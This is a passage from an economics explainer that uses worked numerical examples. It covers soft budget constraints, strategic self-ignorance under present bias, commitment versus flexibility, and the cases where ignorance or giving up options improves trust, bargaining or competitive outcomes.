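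A lender that can afford only the first loan has to promise part of the sale price to the outsider, who can't see whether the lender supervises. If she trusts it to supervise, she will ask for 2 if the project is sold, which on average repays her loan of 1. The lender would then keep 6 from a sale, so supervision would be worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 to it, slightly less than the cost of 2.5. It won't supervise, and the outsider can work this out, so she values the project at 0.8 and refuses to lend 1. Entrepreneurs with bad projects know that they will have to stop after a year, so they don't apply.

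The threat depends on both the original lender's lack of money and the outsider's lack of information. With enough money, the original lender would pay for the second year itself. If the outsider could see the supervision, she could lend on condition that it took place, and the bad project would go ahead. Dewatripont and Maskin mention that a second lender also makes refinancing harder because an agreement among more people is more difficult to arrange.

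The threat also has to matter to the entrepreneurs. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that an entrepreneur with a bad project gains from completing it, through perks or a better reputation, but loses if the lender stops it after a year. If she gained even from a cancelled project, she would apply anyway.

Economists call a lender's inability to refuse more money to a bad project a *soft budget constraint*. János Kornai introduced the idea to describe socialist economies, where firms knew that the state would cover their losses. Most explanations were political, such as the state's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that a lender interested only in profit would have the same problem, though they didn't reject the political explanations. In their account, hard budget constraints need explaining because soft ones are the norm. A central state is especially prone to the problem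 because it can always find or print the money for another loan. A state that also cares about the borrower's welfare will refinance even more readily.

When only small lenders can credibly refuse to refinance bad projects, they don't attract such projects, so they can offer better terms to good ones and drive large lenders out. Dewatripont and Maskin use "small" to mean short of money available to lend, so a huge bank that has already lent everything may count as small. But if bad projects are worth finishing even with poor supervision, small lenders will refinance them too, and large lenders will win because they supervise better.

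### Good projects that take too long

The same refusal can stop projects that are slow but very profitable. Suppose each of the eight good entrepreneurs could instead choose a project that costs 1 now and 1 next year and returns 3 without supervision. After the first year, lenders can't distinguish it from a bad project.

If lenders are small and good entrepreneurs choose quick projects, any project unfinished after a year is probably bad, so an outside lender refuses to refinance it. Knowing this, good entrepreneurs choose quick projects, which confirms the lender's belief. The eight quick projects yield a total profit of 2.4.

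If lenders are large and good entrepreneurs choose slow projects, most unfinished projects are good, and lenders are willing to pay for the second year. They can't tell which two projects are bad, and supervising all ten would cost too much, so each bad project returns only 0.8 and loses 1.2. Total profit is still 8 × 1 − 2 × 1.2 = 5.6, more than twice as much as with quick projects. Yet an economy can remain stuck with small lenders and quick projects, because a large lender that entered the market would attract all the bad projects and only some of the good ones, and would lose money.

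Dewatripont and Maskin thought these two outcomes might resemble a contrast that economists then drew between countries. In this contrast, firms in Britain and the United States relied more on shares and bonds, while banks in Germany and Japan kept long relationships with firms, and investment there seemed less short-sighted. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the countries differed in many other ways, and Dewatripont and Maskin themselves cited research suggesting that the usual picture of German finance was exaggerated.

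### Lenders who hide bad debts

A lender may also give a failing borrower a second loan that isn't worth making, because refusing would mean admitting a loss. In *Passive Creditors*, Schoors and Sonin (2005) start from the observation that creditors often don't pursue their debtors because they don't want to show bad debts on their balance sheets. They model the harm that one creditor's passivity does to others. In a working paper with the same title, Schoors and Sonin (2003) described the problem as particularly severe in countries moving from central planning to markets.

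Here, outsiders' ignorance makes lenders softer. When shareholders or regulators can't see that a loan has gone bad, the bank can go on pretending the loan is sound. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, by contrast, the outside lender refuses to pay because she can't see how well the original lender has supervised the project.

Evidence from Portuguese banks fits this account. Blattner, Farinha and Rebelo (2018), in *When losses turn into loans*, studied an unexpected increase in capital requirements for some of the country's banks in 2011. Bank capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses, and a bank has less of it after admitting that a loan is bad. The affected banks reduced their lending, but they also shifted credit towards struggling firms whose likely losses they had previously underreported. The shortage of capital did not make them firmer with bad borrowers, which shows that financial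 weakness alone won't make a lender's refusal believable. This doesn't refute Dewatripont and Maskin, because their small lender has run out of money to lend, which is different from being short of capital.

Officials who supervise state-owned firms can have a similar motive. Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that they prefer to keep a failing firm afloat and gamble on its recovery, because privatising it would mean recognising the loss and their own failure.

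## Can people gain by keeping their later selves uninformed?

A smoker who plans to quit on Monday, like a lender who plans to refuse a second loan, may no longer want to follow the plan when the time comes. Economists model a person with this time inconsistency as a series of *selves*, one for each date. The earlier self can't dismiss the later one, pay him or give him binding orders, but he can affect what the later self knows, because the later self will remember what the earlier one learns.

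*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) showed that a person in this position may turn down free information about something he enjoys now and may suffer for later.

### Present bias

The standard model of this conflict is *present bias*, an extra preference for whatever is happening now. At date *t*, a present-biased person values his life from then on as

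*U<sub>t</sub>* = *u<sub>t</sub>* + β(δ*u<sub>t+1</sub>* + δ²*u<sub>t+2</sub>* + …),

where *u<sub>t</sub>* is his wellbeing at date *t*, δ is the ordinary discount for each period of waiting, and β is a further discount on everything that isn't immediate. If β is 1, his plans stay consistent. If β is less than 1, he plans to be good next week and then isn't. Seen from today, next week's pleasure and the harm that follows it are both in the future, so β reduces them equally. Next week the pleasure is immediate, and β reduces only the harm.

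Suppose a man can have a drink every Saturday. A drink gives him an immediate benefit of 1 and, with probability *p*, a later harm of 5. He weights future payoffs by β = 0.5. In advance, he values next Saturday's drink at β(1 − 5*p*), so he wants to abstain if *p* is above 0.2. On Saturday, he values it at 1 − 2.5*p*, so he abstains only if *p* is at least 0.4. His earlier and later selves therefore disagree when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.4.

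He initially believes that *p* is 0.45, so he abstains, as his earlier self would wish. A free test would change his estimate to either 0.25 or 0.65, with equal chance. If the estimate rises to 0.65, he still abstains. If it falls to 0.25, he starts drinking, although in advance he values each drink at 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 (leaving out β, which applies equally to both terms). The test therefore lowers his expected payoff by 0.125 every Saturday.

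A test that settled whether drinking harms him would be worth having. There is a 55% chance he would learn that drinking is harmless for him, and he could then enjoy a drink worth 1. Otherwise he would learn that it is certain to harm him, and he would abstain as before. On average he would gain 0.55 every Saturday. Partial information is dangerous because it can reassure him enough to drink when drinking is still a bad idea.

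Sometimes, however, the most anyone can learn is a probability. If some people's genes give them a 25% risk and other people's give them a 65% risk, and nobody can find out more than that, the first test already tells him everything there is to know. It still hurts him. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, as restated in *Persuasion Against Self-Control Problems* (von Wangenheim, 2018), learning everything means learning the exact risk, so even complete learning can leave a person in the range where his selves disagree.

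Ignorance also helps only if the man's starting belief would keep him from drinking. If his belief started at 0.3, he would drink every Saturday without any test, at an expected loss of 0.5. A test that moved his belief to 0.1 or 0.5 would then be well worth taking, because he would stop drinking at 0.5 and be justified in drinking at 0.1.

### Why would he stop looking?

In the model, the person decides each period whether to gather more free evidence and whether to consume. The self who decides whether to take the test is therefore also tempted to drink, and would like a reason to do so. If the test result is 0.25, tonight's drink is worth 1 − 0.625 = 0.375 to him. But his later selves will also know the result, and they will drink every Saturday from then on. If δ is 0.9 from one Saturday to the next, those later Saturdays have a total weight of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and he values each of their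 drinks at −0.25, for a total of −1.125. Even the good result would leave him 0.75 worse off, so he refuses the test. He would take it only if δ were below 0.75.

Carrillo and Mariotti found equilibria in which each self stops learning at certain beliefs, even though more evidence is free. They proved that, whatever the person believes at the start, all of these equilibria strictly *Pareto dominate* the one with complete learning, which means that his successive selves are better off in them.

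In von Wangenheim's version of the model, today's self would make the best choice for today if he learned everything. He stops short of that only if he expects his later selves to choose better as a result, by enough to make up for what he loses today. His earlier selves also care about those later choices, so they gain too.

But learning everything is an equilibrium too. If the man expects to take the test next Saturday anyway, refusing it tonight protects no one, and he may as well benefit from it now. Staying ignorant makes a better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, as with the bargainer who can't see the other's claim. In von Wangenheim's model, fear of the worse equilibrium can sustain the better one. Each self avoids the evidence because he expects that, once he looks, his later selves will learn everything and drink too much from then on.

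The result assumes that the person can't bind himself, for example with a pledge he can't break. If he could commit to abstaining whenever *p* was above 0.2, he could take any test safely, just as parties who can rule out renegotiation lose nothing by observing more. The result also assumes that he would resist temptation if he were sure that drinking would harm him. In this example, harm he is sure of counts for 2.5 on the night, against a pleasure of 1. If it counted for less than 1, he would drink whatever he believed, and ignorance wouldn't help. The model also assumes that he learns nothing about the risk from drinking, and that each drink does the same harm however many he has already had, which leaves out hangovers and addiction.

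Above all, he has to understand his own weakness and predict correctly what he will do, and many people may not. *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka 2019) models someone who is unsure how much self-control he will have and can find out by spending some time on it. A person with consistent preferences always does so when it is worthwhile, but a time-inconsistent person may keep putting it off. So the people who most need Carrillo and Mariotti's strategy may never learn that they need it.

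### Giving a threshold instead of a number

The man with the test can only take it or refuse it. Von Wangenheim considers what the man would choose to learn if he, or a regulator acting for him, could design the information before temptation arose. The best design reveals only whether his risk is above or below a threshold.

Suppose every risk from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the man knows nothing, he assumes a risk of 0.5 and never drinks, which gives him 0. If he learns his exact risk, he drinks whenever it is below 0.4. Judged in advance, the good drinks (below 0.2) add an average of 0.1 a week and the bad ones (between 0.2 and 0.4) subtract 0.1, so exact knowledge also gives him 0. Now suppose he learns only whether his risk is above 0.2. He abstains if it is, because his average risk is then 0.6, and drinks otherwise. He has all the good drinks and none of the bad ones, and gains 0.1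 a week. Similarly, a pass mark can make a student work harder than exact grades would, because it groups different grades together.

The threshold has to be higher when few people face a serious risk. If no risk were above 0.5, for instance, the average risk above 0.2 would be only 0.35, and someone told that his risk was above 0.2 would still drink. The best threshold would then be 0.3, since the average risk above it would be exactly 0.4.

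Von Wangenheim suggests that official alcohol limits and red warning labels on food may work like this, while accepting that there may be other reasons for keeping such messages simple. A crude guideline can work even when anyone can look up the details for free. In the example with equally likely risks, it does so provided δ is at least one half, because people who care enough about later occasions prefer not to look.

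### Ignorance as an excuse

People also avoid information so that they can indulge with a clearer conscience. Thunström, Nordström and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Strategic Self-Ignorance* on 148 people in Stockholm who had come to fill in a survey over lunch. Each chose between chicken with bulgur and roast beef with glass noodles. They knew that one meal had 900 calories and the other 490, but not which was which (the chicken had 900). The researchers then told 55 of them the answer. The other 93 could take a sheet with the answer or a blank one, and 54 of them (58%) took the blank sheet. Everyone could then change their order, and the researchers weighed the leftovers.

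The information might have changed the minds of people whose first choice was the chicken. Among them, those who had to hear the answer ate 558 calories on average, and those who could avoid it ate 676. Within the second group, the 27 who read the answer averaged 546 calories, and the 29 who declined it averaged 798.

The gap between 546 and 798 probably exaggerates the effect of ignorance, since people who care less about calories may be both less likely to read the sheet and more likely to eat a big lunch. The comparison between 558 and 676 is more reliable, because the researchers decided who could avoid the calorie information. It suggests that people ate more when they could avoid the information, but doesn't establish that they were avoiding guilt. Someone with no interest in calories would also have ignored the sheet and eaten the meal he first picked. Thunström and colleagues tried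 to measure present bias with hypothetical questions about money, and found none on average. More biased people were more likely to decline the information, as the researchers' model predicts, but the researchers found this only after removing five extreme answers.

In their model, ignorance makes a person consume more of something harmful, whereas in Carrillo and Mariotti's it makes him consume less. The experiment therefore shows that people refuse free information, but it doesn't support the idea that they do so for self-discipline. It could hardly have done so with a single lunch. Knowing which of the two meals was larger would have been of little use the next day, so participants had no later choices to protect by not knowing.

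In a later experiment in Copenhagen, *Strategic ignorance of health risk* found that 46% of people declined calorie information, and that they ate more than they would have with it. The paper attributed the refusals to *optimal expectations* rather than to problems of self-control. Under optimal expectations, people who don't know the truth can choose to believe something pleasant. In a working paper on the study, Nordström, Thunström and van 't Veld (2018) reported that people who could ignore the information ate about as much as people who had received none.

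This motive undermines the restraint that ignorance is supposed to provide in Carrillo and Mariotti's argument. *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, a survey by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, distinguishes models in which people who avoid information keep their original estimate of the odds from models in which they can choose a more comforting one. The man who refuses the test abstains only because he still believes that his risk is 0.45. If refusing it let him persuade himself that the risk was 0.1, he would drink, and he would have done better to take a conclusive test.

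### How much to leave to the later self

A person who can restrict his later choices directly, for example by putting his savings where he can't touch them, doesn't need to stay ignorant. But his later self will often know something useful, such as that the boiler has broken, and a strict enough plan would prevent him from acting on it. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out how much discretion to leave him.

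In their model, the later self divides a sum of money between spending now, *c*, and saving, *k*. Only he sees θ, a number representing how urgent his current needs are. The earlier self wants him to maximise θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* are the values of spending and saving, but he will maximise θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*). The earlier self can't pay him to comply, but can forbid some choices in advance.

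Suppose there is 100 to divide, θ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, β is 0.8, and both values are logarithmic. The earlier self wants spending to be 100θ/(θ + 1), which ranges from 33 to 60. The later self will choose 100θ/(θ + 0.8), which ranges from 38 to 65. The earlier self never wants spending above 60, whatever θ is, so he loses nothing by refusing when the later self asks for more than that.

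In fact, the earlier self should set the limit lower. A cap imposes the same spending in every case where it binds, so the best cap is the amount the earlier self would choose for the average need in those cases. Here that is about 56. The cap binds whenever θ is above 1, when the average need is 1.25, and the earlier self would want to spend about 56 on a need of 1.25. In the other half of cases, the later self overspends a little but adjusts his spending to his needs. With a stronger bias, β = 0.5, the best cap falls to 50, which the later self would reach even with the smallest need, so he has no useful discretion left.

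Keeping the later self ignorant of his needs would not solve this problem. He would assume an average need of 1 and spend 56, but the earlier self would want him to spend 50. Ignorance works for the drinker because he abstains when he receives no news.

Amador and colleagues proved that the best arrangement always includes a cap on spending, or equivalently a minimum level of savings. Nothing else is needed if *F*(θ) + (1 − β)θ*f*(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the point where the cap starts to bind. Here *f*(θ) is how common need level θ is, and *F*(θ) is the share of needs up to that level. The condition means that greater needs must not become rare too quickly. With β at 0.8, *f* can fall by up to about 6% for each 1% rise in need, so the condition holds easily when all needs are equally likely.

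If greater needs do become rare too quickly, the earlier self can improve on a plain cap by also forbidding a middle range of spending. Someone who would have chosen an amount in that range must then move to its lower or upper end. Moving down corrects his overspending and moving up makes it worse, so the ban helps if most people in the range are near the bottom. It may sometimes be best to let the later self spend more only if he wastes some of the money, because the waste discourages him from claiming a need he doesn't have.

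When a simple cap is enough, the person can impose it on himself by putting part of his money in an account he can't draw on until later, as long as the account pays the same interest as his other savings. Whoever runs the account doesn't have to know anything about his needs.

Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. Citizens may want public spending to respond to circumstances that only the government can judge, but expect the government to spend too much whatever the circumstances. Under the same condition on how needs vary, the best constitutional rule is an upper limit on spending, with full discretion below it. Halac and Yared extend the analysis to a present-biased government that faces lasting shocks, so its needs this year help predict its needs next year.

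## When does refusing to look win trust or a better bargain?

The drinker who refuses a test guards against his own later choices. Refusing to look can also persuade other people to deal with him. Someone who asks what he would have to give up to keep a promise before he agrees to keep it suggests that a large enough sacrifice would change his mind. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) studies this idea with the *envelope game*, in which two people meet repeatedly. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) reduces the game to a single meeting with four stages.

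1. Chance decides whether cooperating will be cheap or costly for one player, the chooser, and the answer goes into an envelope. Both players know the odds.
2. The chooser opens the envelope or leaves it sealed. His partner sees which he does, but not what is inside.
3. The partner continues or leaves. If she leaves, both get 0.
4. If she has continued, the chooser cooperates or defects.

Suppose a player can either cooperate with his partner or defect. If he cooperates, his partner gets 1 and he gets 4 minus a cost of 1 or 5, which leaves him with 3 or −1. If he defects, his partner gets −2 and he always gets 1. Let *p* be the chance that the cost of cooperating is 5.

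A chooser who has looked will cooperate when doing so gives him 3 and defect when it would give him −1, which happens with probability *p*. The partner then expects (1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 1 − 3*p*, so she leaves if *p* is above 1/3. A chooser who hasn't looked expects 3(1 − *p*) − *p* = 3 − 4*p* from cooperating, so he cooperates if *p* is at most 1/2. When *p* is between 1/3 and 1/2, the partner will deal with him only if he doesn't look. At *p* = 0.4, he expects 1.4 if he leaves the envelope sealed and 0 if he opens it.

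When *p* is below 1/3, she will tolerate an occasional defection, so he looks. At *p* = 1/4, for example, he gets 2.5 by looking and 2 by not looking. When *p* is above 1/2, he would defect even without looking, so she leaves whether or not he looks. Unlike the claims game, which had a dozen equilibria, this game has one outcome for each value of *p* (given a rule for breaking ties), because the players move in turn and she sees whether he looked.

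### Small temptations and large betrayals

The limits have a general form. Let *g* be what the chooser gains by cooperating instead of defecting when cooperation is cheap, and *l* what he loses by it when cooperation is costly. Let *b* be the partner's gain from his cooperation, and *d* her loss if he defects when cooperation is costly. Provided he would rather cooperate blind than have no deal, not looking is the equilibrium when

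*b*/(*b* + *d*) < *p* ≤ *g*/(*g* + *l*).

Such values of *p* exist only if *d*/*b* is greater than *l*/*g*, which means defection has to hurt her a great deal while tempting him only a little. Hilbe and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a model in which the envelope contains the chooser's payoff from defecting instead of the cost of cooperating. They added that only the harm she suffers when he is tempted matters, since a chooser who looks defects only then. Refusing to look is therefore most useful when she has the most to lose on the occasions that tempt him most.

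In the repeated version, the chooser also risks the rest of the relationship when he defects. If cooperation is worth 1 to him in each round and there is always an 80% chance of another round, cooperating throughout is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Suppose defecting has a one-in-four chance of bringing him 8 and otherwise brings 3. A chooser who looks will defect when he sees that he would get 8. If he never looks, he expects to get only 4.25 on average from defecting, which is less than 5, so he keeps cooperating.

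Someone who watched only the last stage of the single game would sometimes see the chooser cooperate at a loss, and might call it altruism. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why people help strangers in anonymous, one-off experiments. But the recipient in such an experiment usually can't see whether the giver weighed the cost, so the explanation works only if people carry over habits they formed in situations where others could see this.

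Nobody has to reason backwards for such habits to spread. Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of choosers and a population of partners who copied whatever worked. Choosers had 16 strategies, made up of whether to look and what to do when uninformed, when tempted and when not tempted. Partners had four, depending on how they treated those who looked and those who didn't. At each step, one individual compared his expected payoff with that of another member of his population and copied the other's strategy with probability

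1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*(*π*<sub>other</sub> − *π*<sub>own</sub>)</sup>),

where *s* is the strength of selection. If *s* is 0, he copies at random. If *s* is 1 and the other earns 1.4 more, he copies about 80% of the time.

Hilbe and colleagues found in simulations that cooperation without looking could emerge even from the least promising start, in which every chooser defected without looking and every partner left. All choosers then earn 0, so their strategies drift at random until enough of them cooperate to reward a partner for staying. The theory predicted the outcome reasonably well even in populations of moderate size with continuing mutation, as long as selection was strong enough to remove bad strategies. The simulations answer the objection that the equilibrium demands too much calculation, though they can't show that human trust developed this way.

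### Ignorance as a sign of character

So far, not looking has worked by changing what the chooser will do, but it might also reveal what sort of person he is. Suppose *p* is 0.6. An opportunist who hasn't looked will now defect, because blind cooperation is worth only 0.6 to him and defection is worth 1. But some choosers are loyal and will cooperate whatever the payoffs. Suppose also that the envelope contains a tip worth 1.5 to anyone willing to break his word and worth nothing to anyone else.

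The opportunist prefers to read the tip and lose the partner, which gets him 1.5. If he left the envelope sealed and betrayed her, he would get only 1. The loyal chooser has no use for the tip, so he leaves the envelope sealed and gets 0.6 on average. The partner can therefore safely trust anyone who hasn't looked, even though not looking doesn't change how either kind of chooser would treat her.

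This works only because looking is worth so much to the opportunist. If the tip were worth 0.5, he would leave the envelope sealed, win her trust and then defect. If every opportunist did that, it would make sense for her to continue only if at least two-thirds of choosers were loyal.

In everyday cases, the two explanations are usually hard to tell apart. Hilbe and colleagues mention the suspicion people feel when a romantic partner flirts with someone else. By flirting, the partner may find someone worth leaving for, or he may reveal that he was always likely to leave. Avoiding temptation could make him more trustworthy in the first case, but would only hide what he was like in the second.

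### When he can show what is in the envelope

Looking does less damage if the chooser can prove what he saw. If *p* is again 0.4 and he opens the envelope and shows it to his partner, she continues when cooperation is cheap, because she sees that he will cooperate, and leaves when it is costly. He gets 3 with probability 0.6, an average of 1.8, compared with 1.4 for not looking. Her average falls from 1 to 0.6. She might prefer him to stay ignorant, but she can't credibly threaten to leave once she has seen that cooperation is cheap.

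Showing the envelope is better for him here than not looking because cooperating can leave him with −1, which is worse than no deal. If the worst he could get from cooperating were 0.5, he would still be tempted to defect for 1, but he would prefer cooperating to having no deal. Not looking would then be worth 2.0 to him, more than the 1.8 he gets by showing the envelope.

She can't rely on his word alone in either case, because a chooser who found that cooperation required a large sacrifice would say it required a small one and then defect. She could believe him without proof only if he preferred no deal to defecting, since he would then want her to leave when the sacrifice was large.

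### Knowing too much to strike a deal

The same problem arises in bargaining, where one side's knowledge can make the other suspicious of any offer the informed side accepts. Suppose an owner wants to sell a machine that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound one is worth 8 to him and 10 to the buyer, and a faulty one is worth 2 to him and 4 to her. If neither knows which it is, the machine is worth 5 to him and 7 to her on average. They can agree on a price of 6, which gives each an expected gain of 1.

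If the owner knows whether the machine is sound, and the buyer knows that he knows, she won't pay 8, because he would sell either kind at that price and she would get an average value of 7. At any lower price he would sell only a faulty machine, so she offers 3. He accepts if the machine is faulty, and each gains an average of 0.5. His knowledge hurts him only because he can't prove it. A trustworthy inspection report would restore the other half of the gains, since they could then trade a sound machine for 9 and a faulty one for 3.

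A principal who writes the contract can have the same difficulty. *The Strategically Ignorant Principal* (Bedard 2013) describes a car manufacturer who sells to a dealer and may or may not know whether a new painting process works. If the process fails, each batch of cars costs 4 to make and the dealer can resell *y* batches for (8 − *y*)*y*. If it works, each batch costs 2.9 and he can resell them for (9 − *y*)*y*. The manufacturer makes the offer, so she can ask for everything the dealer will earn.

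When the paint fails, the manufacturer does best by selling 2 batches for 12, for a profit of 4. When it works, she would like to sell 3.05 batches for about 18.1 and make 9.3. But the dealer has no reason to trust that offer, because she could also make it when the paint had failed and earn 5.9 instead of 4. She can convince him by selling 4 batches for 20, since with failed paint that would earn her only 4, no more than selling 2 batches for 12. With working paint it earns her 8.4, which is 0.9 less than she would make if he could see that the paint worked.

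A manufacturer who doesn't know whether her paint will fail has nothing to hide and can offer a single contract based on the average. If the paint has a 70% chance of failing, her expected payoff is 5.36, compared with 5.32 if she knows. Bedard found that ignorance is best when the chance of failure is between 62% and 82%. Above that range, working paint is so rare that the cost of proving it works hardly matters. Below it, an informed manufacturer can offer a list of contracts and choose from it after the dealer has accepted. The list only has to be fair to the dealer on average, so the manufacturer can avoid much of that cost.

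The gain at 70% is under 1%, and it disappears if the two kinds of car differ more. If a batch with working paint costs less than 2.73, the manufacturer can always do better by knowing. In the published version, Bedard (2017) found more generally that a principal who can choose which facts to distinguish may do best to group cases in which her marginal payoffs are similar and separate those in which they differ. He compares ignorance, up to a point, to life insurance with guaranteed renewal, where the insurer gives up the option of using what it learns about the customer during the first term.

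### Being informed only some of the time

Bedard's principal makes the offer, but someone who receives an offer can also gain from ignorance, because the offer will depend on what the other side thinks he knows. Kessler's *The Value of Ignorance* (1998) studies an agent who can choose, before the principal offers a contract, how likely he is to learn a fact that affects both their payoffs. Kessler found that when the fact has two possible values, the possibility of remaining ignorant helps the agent, so he is never perfectly informed in equilibrium, even if the last bit of information is free.

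Suppose a supplier's cost for an order is equally likely to be 60 or 80, and a buyer who values the order at 95 names a price. If the supplier always knows his cost, the buyer can offer 80 and make 15 for certain, or offer 60 and make 35 half the time, an average of 17.5. She offers 60, and he makes nothing. If he never knows his cost, his expected cost is 70, so she offers 70 and he makes nothing on average.

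Now suppose the supplier fails to learn his cost one time in six, and the buyer knows this but can't tell when it has happened. An offer of 60 attracts only a supplier who knows that his cost is low, while an offer of 70 also attracts the uninformed supplier. Each earns her about 14.6 on average. An offer of 80 always succeeds and earns her 15, so she offers 80, and he makes 10 on average.

She offers 80 only if the chance that he is ignorant is between one in seven and one in five. If it were lower, she would go back to offering 60, and if it were higher, she would offer 70 and he would make less than 10. He gains from a small chance of ignorance because it makes a very low offer less likely to succeed without making 70 attractive enough to replace 80.

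### The buyer who half knows what she wants

Customers who read reviews before shopping choose better, but shops may respond by raising their prices. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) asked what a buyer should learn about a good's value to her when the seller sets his price knowing how she learns but not what she has learned. They assumed that learning is free and that supplying the good costs the seller nothing.

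Suppose the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she knows nothing about it, she will pay up to 0.5, so the seller charges 0.5 and takes the whole gain. If she knows her valuation, she buys at price *x* with probability 1 − *x*, so he maximises *x*(1 − *x*) and again charges 0.5. She now buys half the time, and her expected gain is 0.125 and his is 0.25. The remaining 0.125 of the possible 0.5 gain is lost because she sometimes refuses a good that would cost him nothing to supply.

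She can do better by learning only whether her valuation is above or below a number just over 0.618. If it is below, she expects it to be about 0.31, and if it is above, about 0.81. The seller can charge 0.81 and sell 38% of the time, or charge 0.31 and always sell. He chooses the lower price because it earns him very slightly more. She now expects to gain about 0.19 and he expects to gain about 0.31, so both do better than when she knows her exact valuation.

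Roesler and Szentes found the best signal of any kind for the buyer. Her estimates then range from about 0.2 to 0.87, and are distributed so that she buys at any price *x* in that range with probability of about 0.2/*x*. Every price in the range therefore earns the seller about 0.2, and he has no reason to charge more than 0.2. She always buys at that price, even though the good sometimes turns out to be worth less, and her expected gain is about 0.3. What she learns never affects whether she buys, and serves only to keep the seller from gaining by charging more.

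Staying uninformed gets a buyer a better bargain only if the seller knows how she learns. Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021) found in *Learning Before Trading* that when the buyer can privately purchase information at a cost close to zero, the outcome approaches the worst equilibrium possible when learning is free.

### New value, or the other side's money?

Ignorance can create value when knowledge would have prevented or distorted a deal. If the deal would have gone ahead efficiently anyway, ignorance can only move money from one side to the other. The table shows each side's gains and losses in the examples.

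| Who is ignorant, and compared with what | That side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser at *p* = 0.4, compared with looking | +1.4 | +1 |
| Machine's owner, compared with knowing | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Car manufacturer at 70%, compared with knowing | +0.04 | 0 |
| Supplier ignorant one time in six, compared with always knowing | +10 | −2.5 |
| Buyer with one question, compared with knowing exactly | +0.07 | +0.06 |
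| Buyer with the best signal, compared with knowing exactly | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| Buyer with the best signal, compared with knowing nothing | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The manufacturer's gain has to be new value, because she already takes everything the dealer could earn. The supplier's gain is partly new value and partly a transfer from the buyer. When he always knows his cost, half the orders go unfilled, and filling them adds 7.5 on average. The other 2.5 of his gain comes from the buyer. The customer with the best signal recovers the 0.125 lost under exact knowledge and takes roughly another 0.05 from the seller. Compared with knowing nothing, when trade was already certain, her whole gain comes out of the seller's profit.

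Where the gain comes from affects whether the other side will help preserve the ignorance. The partner in the envelope game wants the chooser to leave the envelope sealed, and will walk away if he opens it. The seller facing a buyer with the best signal would earn 0.25 instead of 0.2 if the buyer knew exactly what the good was worth to her, so he has a reason to offer her a free trial.

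## When does a less capable or less flexible representative do better against rivals?

A buyer who knows little about a good can sometimes get it for less, because the seller has to plan around her ignorance. A firm can influence its rivals in a similar way by giving up an ability, since inability, like ignorance, leaves rivals fewer plans to consider. The firm gains if its rivals' response is worth more to it than the options it gave up.

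### Giving up some options and keeping others

*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies games in which players first choose which, if any, of their own actions to rule out, and then play with the rest. In a small example from *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022), one player gains by ruling out the action she would always prefer.

Suppose a manufacturer and its supplier can each prepare for an old design or a new one. If both choose the new design, each earns 2. If both choose the old one, each earns 1. If only the supplier prepares for the new design, the manufacturer earns 3 and the supplier nothing. If only the manufacturer does, neither earns anything. Whatever the supplier chooses, the manufacturer earns 1 more from the old design, so the supplier prepares for the old design too, and each earns 1. If the manufacturer first scraps its old machines, the supplier prepares for the new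 design and each earns 2.

As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out, one-sided promises of this kind can't bring about mutual cooperation in the *prisoner's dilemma*. In that game, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A player who gives up defection makes it safe for the other to defect.

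Ruling out a temptation can still help if the player keeps a way to punish a rival who doesn't rule it out too. Suppose two shops can each charge full price, offer a discount or hold a clearance sale. The table shows invented earnings for a shop under each combination.

| The shop's choice | Rival charges full price | Rival discounts | Rival holds a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 6 | 1 | 1 |
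| Discount | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Clearance | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Discounting is each shop's best choice whatever the other does, so both discount and earn 4. If one shop commits itself to full price, its rival discounts and earns 8, while the committed shop earns 1. But if both shops give up only the discount, leaving full price and a clearance, full price is always the better option, so both charge it and earn 6. If one shop keeps the discount, it will use it, and the other will respond with a clearance, which earns 2 instead of the 1 it would get at full price. The shop that kept the discount then earns 2 instead of 6. Without the clearance option, that shop would earn 8, so the arrangement depends on the option even though neither shop ends up using it.

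Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, give this as the usual reason players in such models keep several options when they could commit to one. As with earlier restrictions, the good outcome is possible but not certain, because if each shop expects the other to keep its discount, both keep it and earn 4.

Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, examined games in which two players choose from a continuous range, such as a tax rate. They found that if each player can only fix a single action or stay completely flexible, the players end up either in one of the original equilibria or in an outcome that could have arisen if one of them had moved first. Many more outcomes become possible when players can commit to part of the range. For example, two countries that compete for investment might each promise a minimum tax rate, which would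 slow a race to the bottom without any outside body to enforce a treaty. But Bade and colleagues also showed that such promises almost never achieve a fully efficient outcome.

Ishii shows that players with a short list of separate actions can do better by giving up options gradually. The published version of *Bilateral commitment* found that the number of rounds makes no difference in its setting. In one of Ishii's games, the players earn 1 each without commitments and at most 2 each after a single round of definite commitments. With four rounds, one can earn 9 and the other 10, because each gives up a temptation only after seeing the other give one up.

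*Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) studies this kind of step-by-step process. If players can only remove whole actions, deciding whether they can reach a given outcome is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as games get larger. If players can also give up particular ways of randomising between actions, they can reach every desirable outcome, and Deng and Conitzer give an efficient way to get close to any of them. A follow-up, *Disarmament Games With Resource*, notes that real disarmament usually removes a resource, and with it every strategy that needs the resource. For example, a country that scraps its bombers to reassure a neighbour can't use them against anyone else either.

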